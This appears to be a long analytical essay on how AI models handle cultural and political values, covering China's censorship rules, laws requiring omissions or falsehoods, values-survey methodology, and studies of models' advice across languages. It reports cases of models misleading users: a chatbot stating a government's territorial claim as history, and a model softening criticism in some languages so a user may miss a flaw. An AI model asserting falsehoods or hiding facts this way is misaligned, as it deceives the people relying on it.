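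Under the heading of pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept. Claude should help people on their own terms, take objections seriously and be wary of making the world more uniform, but it need not try to please everyone. On politically contested questions, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions to itself, as a mediator or civil servant would. This reticence applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should normally say so, even if the answer is unwelcome.

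Anthropic's position on objectivity is close to OpenAI's, and a user in Tehran or Tallinn might not notice the difference. The companies differ mainly in how they handle pressure from whoever deploys the model. OpenAI's approach depends heavily on who the customer is, while Anthropic relies on an honesty standard under which Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. The standard covers false impressions deliberately created through true statements or selective framing. An operator can tell Claude to avoid a subject, but Claude should still be willing to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere.

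Applied to the reported Emirati request, the standard would let a ministry keep its chatbot off politics but not have it present the monarchy's line as established fact. Anthropic also leaves itself some room, however. The constitution covers its general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some models it trains for specialised purposes do not fully fit it. A government's version could be one of them. (Whether the constitution carries its authors' own cultural bias is a further question, which researchers can test.)

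### China's rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers that offer models to the public to uphold the official "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

China's official list of core socialist values has twelve items, including democracy, freedom, equality, justice and honesty. Few people anywhere would object to most of them, and a survey might find strong support for all twelve in Canada. The requirement is restrictive because the Communist Party decides what the words mean. Chinese citizens who disagree with the party's reading of "democracy" are still part of Chinese culture, so a model that follows the requirement is following the government and does not necessarily reflect the culture.

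In February 2024, Chinese standards officials issued a technical document on how providers should test their models. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. The questions it should not refuse have to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups and history.

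So a provider cannot avoid trouble by having its model decline all political questions. The model has to discuss the political system, and its answers must also pass a content review. The two sets of questions do not by themselves force the model to say anything false, since it can describe the National People's Congress accurately. But they put pressure on the provider to supply the approved answer, because the model cannot refuse every political question.

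In January 2025, journalists asked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it replied that the subject was beyond its scope. When they asked about Taiwan, it replied that the island had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. This presented a political claim as history, though the Qing empire annexed the island only in the 1680s and the People's Republic has never governed it.

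The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that both China and the United States are trying to control what their models say. The American measures are much narrower. An executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts them. It does not regulate what companies may offer the public. But a government that decides what counts as neutral can still influence those products through its purchases, because developers may prefer to train one model for everyone.

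### Leaving something out and asserting something false

Suppose a student asks how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union. In June 1940, Soviet troops occupied the country after an ultimatum from Moscow. In July, voters could choose only from a list of approved candidates. The new parliament asked to join the Soviet Union, which annexed Estonia in August.

Now imagine a country where one law forbids any mention of the troops, or where another law requires every account to state that Estonia joined freely. If the law only forbids a mention, the model can comply and remain honest:

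> I can't describe Soviet troops' role in these events because a law in this country restricts what I can publish about it. That leaves an important gap in my answer, so I'd look for another source on the summer of 1940.

The student has learned less than she should have, but nothing false. She knows roughly where the gap is and who is responsible for it.

Disclosure cannot do the same for the law that requires a false statement. The model might write that Estonia joined freely and add that the law obliges it to say so. If the government allows the addition, readers can see that the model is only reporting an official position, and the model can go on to give the evidence against it. But a government that wants people to believe the claim has good reason to forbid the addition. Without it, the student has no way of knowing that the model is telling her something it has every reason to think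 false.

A label makes a required statement honest only by presenting it as a quotation. OpenAI's promise to identify added information is therefore useful if the label appears next to the statement and names its source. A general warning in the terms of service that some answers reflect local requirements would not help a student reading about 1940.

Developers can let a model obey a law that requires it to leave something out, if the model discloses the omission and the omission does not put anyone in danger. The model can also pass on an official statement if it identifies it as one. It should not assert in its own voice something it has good reason to think is false, whatever the law requires. If its only legal options on a subject are to lie or to say nothing, it should say nothing.

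A tie-break rule in OpenAI's Spec supports the same conclusion. When two of the Spec's top-ranking rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which includes refusing to answer but not making a false statement. The tie-break does not settle every case, because many rules about honesty and objectivity may rank below the top level.

Many laws that require silence are reasonable. An English court may forbid anyone to name a child who has given evidence, and a model should comply without hinting at who the child is. Its notice that it is withholding something can then be very short. A developer should object when a law hides something that people need to judge their government or protect themselves. Even then, a model that openly withholds the information does less damage than one that gives a false answer.

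### When an omission misleads

Critics of this rule can object that it overstates the difference between silence and lying. A model could also answer the student's question by saying, "In July 1940, Estonians elected a parliament. It applied to join the Soviet Union, which admitted the country in August." Each statement is true, but she would naturally conclude that Estonia joined freely. A government that forbids any mention of the troops therefore achieves almost the same result as one that requires the lie.

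The objection is correct about this answer. OpenAI's February statement partly addresses it by protecting the balance of facts as well as their substance, and Anthropic counts a deliberately selective framing as deception. But the exception for legal compliance applies to this kind of case, so whether the student is misled depends on the content of the notice. A notice that mentions the Soviet troops would probably stop the student from drawing the wrong conclusion, but "Some content is unavailable in your region" would not.

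The developer can therefore test an answer together with its notice by asking whether someone who trusts both would come away with a false belief about the thing they asked. If so, the model should withhold the partial answer and say only that it cannot properly explain how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union. This is irritating for the student, who may only want two sentences for her homework, but she will at least know to look elsewhere.

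A government may also forbid the model to say what it is leaving out, perhaps because "I can't describe the part that Soviet troops played" reveals that they played one. The government may accept a vaguer notice, as long as the model then declines the whole question. If the law forbids even that, an answer that looks complete falsely implies that nothing is missing, and the developer should treat the omission as a false assertion.

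At that point it may have to block the subject for everyone in the country, announce the restriction from abroad or stop offering the product there. Most people use a model for ordinary things, and if the product were withdrawn, a mother who needs help with a six-year-old would lose it because of a dispute about 1940. She might switch to a model that the government controls more tightly. Albergotti suggests that people in countries with strict censorship will instead turn to open models that run on their own devices.

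If a government requires a model to state falsehoods, the developer should try hard to negotiate for the model to openly decline those questions before it either complies or leaves. Complying would keep the service running, and some people might accept a few falsehoods on subjects that hardly anyone asks about for that reason. But users cannot tell which answers are affected. Once they learn that the model lies about some things when a government tells it to, they have reason to doubt what it tells them about medicines or the penalty for attending a wedding, a doubt that openly declining a question does not create.

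## What surveys can and cannot show about a culture's values

A developer that wants to sort value differences in advance needs to know what people in each country value, and most of the evidence comes from surveys. The best known is the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. Its European sister project, the European Values Study, reports that the two interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022. Researchers also compare models' answers with these results, so any errors in the surveys carry over into tests of models.

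### How a country gets its score

One question concerns children. The interviewer shows a list of eleven qualities that a child can learn at home, such as independence, hard work, good manners and obedience, and asks which of them are especially important. Respondents can choose up to five. Turning their answers into a national score for obedience takes several steps:

1. A national team draws a random sample of adults who live in private households. For the 2017–2022 round, the target in all but the smallest countries was the equivalent of 1,200 randomly chosen people.
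2. The team translates the English questionnaire into every language that at least 15 per cent of the population speaks. Most interviews are face to face, usually in the respondent's home.
3. Analysts record a 1 for each person who chose obedience and a 0 for everyone else.
4. They give more weight to groups that the sample missed. If young men are 10 per cent of adults but only 5 per cent of the sample, each young man's answer counts double.
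5. The score is the weighted average, Σwx / Σw, where x is a person's 1 or 0 and w is their weight.

The British score for obedience was 11 per cent in 2022, according to The Independent's *Imagination and hard work in children trumps obedience, study finds*. With 1,200 respondents, the margin of error from sampling would be about 1.8 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Leaving obedience out does not mean rejecting it, because a respondent may care about five other qualities more. British respondents still want well-behaved children, since 85 per cent chose good manners. The News International reports that this put Britain sixth, not far behind Egypt (96 per cent), Nigeria (89) and Morocco (88). A developer who saw only the obedience figure would get a poor idea of what British families value.

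Surveys also leave out some people and some questions. They do not ask a fifteen-year-old girl about the right age for marriage, though they may ask her father. They sample private households, which excludes workers who live in company dormitories. People whose first language has few speakers may have to answer in their second. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) notes that survey teams in certain countries routinely drop questions on taboo subjects, which are often the ones a developer most wants to know about.

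### How much a country tells you about a person

A larger sample makes a national average more precise, but it doesn't make the people surveyed any more alike. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that researchers in the latest round interviewed roughly three times as many people in South Africa as in other countries, because its population is so diverse, and got the margin of error below 2 per cent.

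Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared agreement about values within and between countries. Their three datasets covered about 169,000 people: students and teachers in 67 countries, the general public in 19 European countries, and the public in 62 countries from the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity seemed to be both shared within cultures and different between them. That exception matters here because Schwartz's definition of conformity includes honouring parents, which many family disputes are about.

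How much values vary by country depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) divides the variation in answers to the World Values Survey into differences between countries and differences between people in the same country. In data from 59 countries, differences between countries accounted for an average of 9 per cent of the variation on questions about science and technology and 31 per cent on questions about sexuality. Their share did not exceed half in any domain, so even on sex and religion, answers varied more within countries than between them.

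Percentages of variance are hard to picture, but some simple arithmetic turns them into something more useful. Imagine two equally large groups, one from each of two countries, whose answers follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. Take the standard deviation within a country as the unit, and let d be the distance between the two averages. Each average is d/2 from the midpoint, so the variance between the countries is d²/4, while the variance within them is 1. The share of the total that country explains is therefore

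R = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4), which rearranges to d = 2√(R / (1 − R)).

If country explains 10 per cent of the variance, the gap between two countries' averages (d) is 2√(0.1/0.9), or about 0.67 standard deviations. A model that uses only a person's country to predict whether they fall above or below the midpoint between those averages will be wrong about anyone who is more than 0.33 standard deviations from their own country's average in the direction of the other country. In a normal distribution that is 37 per cent of people, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, so knowing the country helps, but not much. If one person were picked at random from each country, the person from the lower-scoring country would score higher about one time in three.

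The same formula gives a rough idea of what nationality is worth on other subjects.

| Subject | Share of variance between countries | Distance between two averages | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 0.63 | 38% |
| Economic values | 13% | 0.77 | 35% |
| Corruption; migration | 17% | 0.91 | 33% |
| Religion | 26% | 1.19 | 28% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 1.34 | 25% |

These are illustrations, since the survey covers many countries rather than two, and answers to few real questions follow a neat bell curve. Countries at opposite extremes are also further apart than the table suggests. If countries' average views on sexuality followed a bell curve, a country two standard deviations more permissive than average and one two standard deviations less permissive would be about 2.7 units apart, and the guess would be wrong for only 9 per cent of people.

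That is the best case for going by nationality, but I still wouldn't rely on it. The 9 per cent are probably heavily overrepresented among people in a hostile country who ask a model about same-sex relationships.

### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

So far I have assumed that a question about obedience measures the same attitude in every country. Perhaps it doesn't. A person's answer depends on how strongly they hold a value and on how the question strikes them, and researchers often write this as

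x = τ + λη + ε,

where x is the answer, η is the strength of the value, λ is how much the answer changes as the value gets stronger, τ is the starting point and ε is random error. Suppose the word for obedience suggests a well-trained dog in one language and a considerate child in another. Parents who want exactly the same behaviour would then choose the word at different rates, because τ differs. Comparing two countries' averages makes sense only if both τ and λ are the same in each. If only λ is the same, researchers can still compare how the value relates to other things, such as age. A measure that passes such tests has measurement invariance.

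The main dispute is about the two indices behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The first index combines answers about God, abortion, national pride and respect for authority with a measure of how much people value obedience and religious faith in children. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether indices of this kind measure the same thing across the countries in the survey, and concluded that in general they do not.

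Welzel and Inglehart replied that this is the wrong test. They argued that an index can combine separate things, as an index of human development combines income and life expectancy, and that the parts need not correlate within every country. They judged an index by whether its scores predict what they should, such as how democratic a country is, and these scores do. Welzel and colleagues added in 2021 that tests can fail because answer scales have few options. When nearly everyone gives the highest or lowest answer, there is little variation from which to estimate λ.

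Critics reply that an index can predict wealth and democracy and still be biased, as Ronald Fischer and colleagues argue in their 2023 commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does Not Rule Out Systematic Bias*. If people in rich democracies read a question differently from people elsewhere, the bias will correlate with wealth and democracy, and the index will appear valid.

A developer can leave most of this debate to specialists, because even if Welzel and Inglehart are entirely right, their position would not help a model infer what an individual values. They accept that the components of an index may not correlate among people within a country. If they don't, a high national score for traditional values would give a model no reason to think that a woman who prays every day also wants obedient children.

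Some questionnaires measure values more reliably than others. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested a newer questionnaire on 53,472 people in 32 language versions, and it measured 15 of its 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Reliability means that questions about the same value get consistent answers within a group. This is a lower standard than showing that average scores can be compared between groups, and a developer should check which standard a study has met before using it to rank countries.

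### Measuring yourself against your neighbours

Even a well-translated question can mislead when it asks people to rate themselves, because they judge themselves against the people around them. A man who is 5 feet 9 may call himself tall where the average is 5 feet 8, while a man who is 5 feet 11 may call himself short where the average is 6 feet. Comparing their answers would suggest that the shorter man is taller. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues named this the reference-group effect and argued that it also distorts comparisons of values.

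Most experts think that East Asians put more weight on the group, and North Americans more on the individual. But among 76 comparisons in published studies, only 42 pointed that way and 34 the other way, about what chance would produce. Fourteen academic specialists on Japan, who had lived there for almost 24 years on average, nevertheless agreed with the usual view on every item of a standard questionnaire.

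Heine and colleagues then gave that questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese students on exchange in Canada. Everyone filled it in three times, once with the usual wording, once comparing themselves with most Japanese, and once comparing themselves with most North Americans.

- With the usual wording, the Canadians rated themselves as more independent, but no less attached to the group.
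- When each side compared itself with the other country, the Canadians came out as clearly more independent and the Japanese as clearly more attached to the group.
- When each side compared itself with its own country, the difference in independence vanished, and the Canadians appeared more attached to the group than the Japanese.

So changing whom people had in mind was enough to reverse a national difference.

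The respondents could have been repeating stereotypes about the two countries. To address this, Heine and colleagues pooled earlier studies in which nobody had mentioned a comparison. Canadian students of European descent were more independent and less attached to the group than Canadian students of Asian descent, as the usual view predicts. But Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese students on both independence and attachment to the group. The expected pattern therefore appeared within one country, where people presumably compare themselves with the same neighbours, but only partly between countries. All of these differences were small, explaining at most 4 per cent of the variance.

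The reference-group effect is real, but researchers disagree about its size. Some psychologists, including Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka, think the questionnaires are right about Japan and the experts are wrong. Fischer and Schwartz say they ruled out the effect as an explanation of their own results. The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* offers another test. If people judged their social status only against their compatriots, average ratings should be much the same in rich and poor countries, but people in richer countries placed themselves higher. This shows that local comparison doesn't always hide a real difference. The finding may not extend to values such as independence, because almost everyone has some idea of whether their country is rich, while far fewer people know how independent the average Canadian is.

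Rating scales cause other problems too. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale while Americans readily gave high scores. The question about children avoids some of this problem because people choose from a list instead of rating themselves from 1 to 7. Even so, what a parent considers "especially" important may depend on what other parents nearby neglect.

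### Private views and public norms

People can also be wrong about their own society. In Saudi Arabia, husbands have traditionally had a large say in whether their wives take jobs. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied about 500 young married men in Riyadh for *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). The men attended sessions of roughly 30, with others from the same area. Each man said privately whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room agreed, with a reward for accuracy.

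Eighty-seven per cent agreed that women should be allowed to. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others did.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man could choose either a small gift card or to sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group, and about 6 per cent had gone to an interview, compared with 1 per cent. The study found no clear increase in the number of wives with jobs. The men were young and lived in the capital, so their views may not match those of older or rural Saudis.

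In this case the survey worked, since the men revealed their views once they could answer in private. Someone who had watched what they did, or asked them what people in Riyadh think, would have got the wrong answer. A question about "people here" measures something different from a question about "you". Privacy also matters, because when an interviewer visits a family at home, a father-in-law may be within earshot.

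In the experiment, one accurate figure was enough to change what some of the men did, so a model's description of a culture can also affect how people in it behave. A model that tells a Saudi husband that men in his country disapprove of working wives would repeat the mistake that was holding some of these men back. Models should therefore be as careful with claims about a user's culture as with medical facts, and should specify whose views they are describing and what the evidence is.

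### Surveys go out of date

The share of British respondents who chose obedience as an especially important quality in a child fell from half in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2022. King's College London's *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness* (2023) places Britain among the countries that value obedience least. A developer who still relied on the 1998 figure in 2022 would have wrongly concluded that the country was evenly divided on the question.

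The World Values Survey is repeated in most countries about every five years, and each round takes several years to complete. The current round began in January 2024 and runs until 2026 (University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*), so much of the published data predates it. Opinion can change quickly between rounds, especially after a war, a protest movement or a change in the law.

Comparing survey rounds is also difficult because each round normally interviews different people. The fall in Britain could mean that parents changed their minds, that stricter generations died, or both. The Dutch team has added a panel that questions the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026 (PolComm's *World Value Survey*), which can separate these causes. The distinction affects how a model should treat older users, because a British grandmother is more likely to think much as her daughter does if people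 changed their minds than if generations replaced one another.

### What a developer can still use them for

A ranking of countries by how much their people value obedience is reliable only if almost all the problems discussed above are avoided. It is much easier to show that people within one country disagree, and the developer does not need to compare the result with any other country's. If 40 per cent of respondents in a country choose obedience and 60 per cent don't, moderate errors in translation or sampling won't change the conclusion that people there are divided.

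Surveys are therefore best used to flag contested questions. When a substantial minority disagrees with the majority, the developer should not write "people in this country believe" into any instruction, and the model should ask the user or set out more than one view. Oh and colleagues give the example of gun control. Discussing it mainly in terms of individual liberty is recognisably American, but a great many Americans care more about public safety. In a country where people have reason to fear giving the wrong answer, the developer should treat the reported minority as a minimum, because even a survey that finds almost no dissent may reflect respondents' caution.

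Developers can also use surveys to identify defaults that many users may not share. If a model's usual advice on raising children assumes that independence matters and obedience doesn't, a high score for obedience in another country suggests that many users there may not share the assumption. The developer should then make the assumption visible or remove it. Switching to the opposite default for that country would create the same problem for users there who value independence. The evidence is stronger when it comes from several surveys that word their questions differently, because the same fault is less likely to affect all of them.

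Survey results cannot determine whether a difference belongs in the deep class, because the floor does not change with local majority opinion. They can indicate how often the model will have to decline something and how much explaining it will need to do.

### Why they cannot describe the person asking

Suppose the woman who wants to know whether to move her father into a care home comes from a country that leans towards family duty rather than independence. If country explains 10 per cent of the variance in how people rank the two, the earlier arithmetic gives a 63 per cent chance that she leans towards duty too, or odds of about 1.7 to 1.

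Suppose the model asks her, and she says that she puts independence first. If people answer such a question truthfully nine times out of ten, her reply divides the odds that she leans towards duty by nine, from 1.7 to 1 down to about 0.19 to 1, a probability of 16 per cent. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, but her answer would outweigh her nationality even if people answered truthfully only two times in three.

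In practice, the case for inferring her values from her country is even weaker, because she chose to write to a model about a care home, which already makes her unlike the average survey respondent.

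## How well models read the values in play

Suppose the woman who is deciding about her father's care writes to a model in Spanish from Chicago. The model could misread her in three ways. It might treat her as Spanish when her family is Mexican. It might correctly identify her family as Mexican but misrepresent what Mexicans think about care homes. Or it might advise her to protect her own life and career, presenting one ranking of values among several as common sense. Researchers have tested models for all three errors, but many of their tests cannot distinguish between them.

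### Guessing the user's culture

The language of a prompt is the one clue to the values in play that a model always has. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested how much it helps by putting 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers. The instruction brought them closer to what people in that country say than switching to its language did, and combining the two worked no better than giving the instruction in English.

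One reason is that many countries share a language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, whether 13 acts such as divorce and cheating on taxes can ever be justified. They used the questionnaires of the World Values Survey and its European sister project, in the languages each country's interviewers had used. Twelve of the places they covered, including Mexico and Uruguay, had used only Spanish, so the model's score was the same for all of them, however much their people differ. Its answers varied between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

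An April 2026 audit of personal advice separates the two clues more cleanly. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten dilemmas, such as whether to marry the person one's family has chosen, and sent them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The American version was in English and named no country. The versions for nine other countries used the local language, English with a sentence such as "I am from India", or the local language with such a sentence. Two other models scored all 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The American answers averaged 4.23. The table gives the averages for six of the other countries, each based on 30 answers.

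| Country | Local language, country not named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |

When a Nigerian user sent the same message as an American and did not mention Nigeria, both got much the same advice. Writing in Hindi changed the advice almost as much as naming India did. Writing in Japanese changed it less than naming Japan did, even though nearly everyone who writes Japanese lives in Japan. Shared languages are therefore only part of the reason models adapt their advice less when users don't name their country.

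These studies measure how models react to clues, but not how often they draw the wrong conclusions from them. None tests a user whose language, location and upbringing point to different countries, such as a Filipino nurse writing in English from Riyadh, even though models are most likely to guess wrong about such users.

### Pictures of a culture

Naming a culture helps only if the model can portray it reasonably accurately. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared how models portray many countries with survey results on six dimensions. The models placed all the countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale and far from the survey values. Such a model is unlikely to insult anyone with a crude stereotype, but it also has little information that would help a user in a particular country.

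Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected better evidence about the people themselves in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. They recruited more than 700 people with lasting ties to China, Japan, South Korea or Singapore, who filled in standard value questionnaires. The participants also chose situations they considered realistic and important in their culture, and explained which values should come first in each.

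When Yao and colleagues had models simulate members of these communities, naming the culture made the answers more accurate. But the simulated people varied less than the real ones and resembled some subgroups much more than others. A model that correctly identified a daughter's nationality would still give her a poor answer if her views were common in her country but not in the subgroup the simulations most resembled.

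A person's answers to the questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in a concrete situation, and their priorities could reverse from one topic to another. People also reached the same decision for different reasons. Two daughters might both take their fathers in, one because she considers it her duty and the other because her father asked. If the fathers later change their minds, the daughters will need different advice. So a model trained only on survey results, or only on which answers people prefer, could misjudge what matters to them.

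The sample covers four Asian societies and does not exactly match their populations. The choice of situations may also make the models look better than they are. Yao and colleagues first used models to filter the candidate situations, and kept only those where the models' answers differed between cultures. That would remove any situation where the models missed a real cultural difference.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models had absorbed an outdated stereotype of Japan, because their advice to Japanese users was 0.43 points more collectivist than Japanese survey answers, but his calculation doesn't support this very well. He converted each country's survey average to a scale from 1 to 5 and subtracted it from the score for the advice. Japan's converted average is exactly 5.00 on both religion and divorce. If the conversion worked as he describes, every Japanese respondent would have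 had to give the same extreme answer. More likely, the conversion stretched the countries' averages to fill the scale. Those two questions are the baseline for four of the ten dilemmas, and on those four no advice could count as more individualist than Japan.

His conclusion still has some support, because the models did give more collectivist advice when told that a user was Japanese. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that models' answers lean towards four countries, including Japan. If both findings hold, a user who says she is Japanese may move the model away from what most Japanese people think.

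### Advice that assumes one ranking

Across all ten countries, Jeripity Venkata found the models' advice 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. The stretched scale makes these sizes unreliable. The comparison for the two marriage dilemmas may also contain a mistake. It uses a question on divorce that he numbers Q45, but Vicario and colleagues list the World Values Survey's divorce question as Q185.

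The dilemmas are a larger problem. In one, a woman whose husband expects her to stop working writes, "I do not want to give up my career." The audit treats advice to keep her job as a sign of bias if people in her country tend to favour men for jobs, but their opinions are no reason to ignore what she wants. Another user has been anxious for almost a year and has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist. The audit compares the advice to this user with how religious the country is. Much of what it counts as imposed individualism may therefore be models responding to what users said.

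A fairer test is the dilemma of an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home, because this user doesn't state a preference. The models' advice leaned towards individualism here too, though the size of its gap from local opinion again depends on the doubtful scale. However, when a user wanted to challenge a manager's decision, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey answers would suggest.

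Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a study from Ghent University, asked whose values models express when nobody has told them whom they are talking to. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. A person's score for one question is

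A = 1 − |p − m| / R,

where p is the person's answer, m is the model's answer and R is the number of possible answers. If the person picks 1 and the model picks 4 on a five-point scale, A is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. Averaging over the questions gives a person's overall agreement with the model.

The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and from more western parts of Europe. Religion and occupation mattered too. A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 social characteristics together, and the two combined explained considerably more. So a model that adapted to the average Pole would still suit some Poles much better than others. (Haidt and colleagues found a similar class divide within cities.)

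A model that always chose the middle of a five-point scale could never score below 0.6, so a high score may reflect caution rather than agreement. The overall figures, from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models. Another limitation is that Wightman and colleagues asked every question in English.

The study by Vicario and colleagues suggests that the model's lean toward Western values depends on the subject. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed close to the range typical of rich Western countries, whatever language it was using. It condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging more strictly than people almost everywhere, which would not be a problem for a developer with a rule against bribery. Its answers on political violence are more worrying. People in nearly every country reject it,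 but the model was more accepting, and its answers varied more from language to language. A model's minimum standards should stay the same across languages on this kind of subject. The test is worth repeating on a current model.

### The same model in twenty languages

Few people ask a model to fill in a survey, so what it does in ordinary conversations matters more. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users asked Claude for something subjective. The conversations were spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. An automated tool running on Claude recorded which of 339 values Claude expressed in each one. The researchers reduced these values to four axes, based on which ones tended to occur together. One axis runs from warmth to rigour. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

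Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more humour, polite language and praise for people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Anthropic points out that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask Claude about the same business plan could end up with different ideas of how good it is.

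Part of this difference may be politeness. Languages have different conventions for softening criticism, and a model should follow them. But if the Hindi speaker does not learn that her sales forecast is unrealistic, the model has changed the content of its advice and not just the tone. The axes do not show how often that happens, because they measure the values Claude expressed, not whether it left out facts. They also capture only 15 per cent of the variation in its expressed values. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences or how many of them users would want.

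### Whether a constitution carries a culture

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written constitution, whose principles the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, argues that this fixes one tradition's values in the model. His argument has four steps:

1. The constitution's authors selected and interpreted its principles within a mainly Western liberal tradition.
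2. The text that models learn from already leans the same way.
3. A principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" has no stopping point, so training on it pushes a model towards the end of the scale.
4. The constitution therefore strengthens the lean of the training text when it might have corrected it.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries disagree about them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with Libya's (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. For example, it rated how justifiable homosexuality is at 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave very similar answers.

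Pourdavood's phrase "beyond all human populations" makes Claude's answers sound more alarming than they are. He compares one respondent with national averages, and an average reaches the end of a scale only if everyone gives the same extreme answer. Millions of people would also answer 10. The question of whether drug addicts would be unwelcome neighbours allows only the answers 1 and 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so anyone who answers it falls outside the range. A floor might require several of the other extreme answers, such as that parents should never beat their children. Claude's answer on how equal incomes should be is better evidence for his case, because it also fell outside the range of national averages and reasonable people rank the values behind that question differently.

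Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice, such as a father asking what to do now that his son has come out as gay. In 91 per cent of its answers, Claude either recommended one side or set out several views while leaning towards one. It left the matter to the user's own values or culture in 3.5 per cent. Adding "I'm writing to you from Egypt", or naming any of 11 other countries instead, did not significantly change its position. A steady position is right for facts and for the floor. But where people can reasonably rank the values differently, an answer that surveys the options and then leans towards one may be harder to recognise as partisan than one that simply gives an opinion.

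It is much less clear whether the constitution is responsible. Pourdavood accepts that he cannot separate its effect from that of the training text. All ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* had similar profiles, whichever company made them. In the audit by Jeripity Venkata, Claude and GPT-5.4 were almost equally individualist, although OpenAI does not train its models on Anthropic's constitution. If other training methods produce much the same lean, the constitution may add little to it.

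The document he describes was also less one-sided than his argument implies. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reproduces principles from that older constitution, including two that required the model to choose the response least likely to offend people from non-Western traditions or from nations that are less industrialised, rich or capitalistic. But avoiding offence is a weak protection, because a model can be polite to a daughter while assuming she should put her career first.

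Both Claude models he tested are older than the current constitution of January 2026. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 version consisted of short rules taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the current one describes broad values and relies on Claude's judgment. This change could reduce the influence of any single rule, or it could increase the influence of the training text. Finding out would require two models that differ only in their constitution, which a developer could train but an outsider could not.

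### When the format matters more than the country

Much of this evidence depends on models having stable cultural values to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether they do. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for the words of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same questions.

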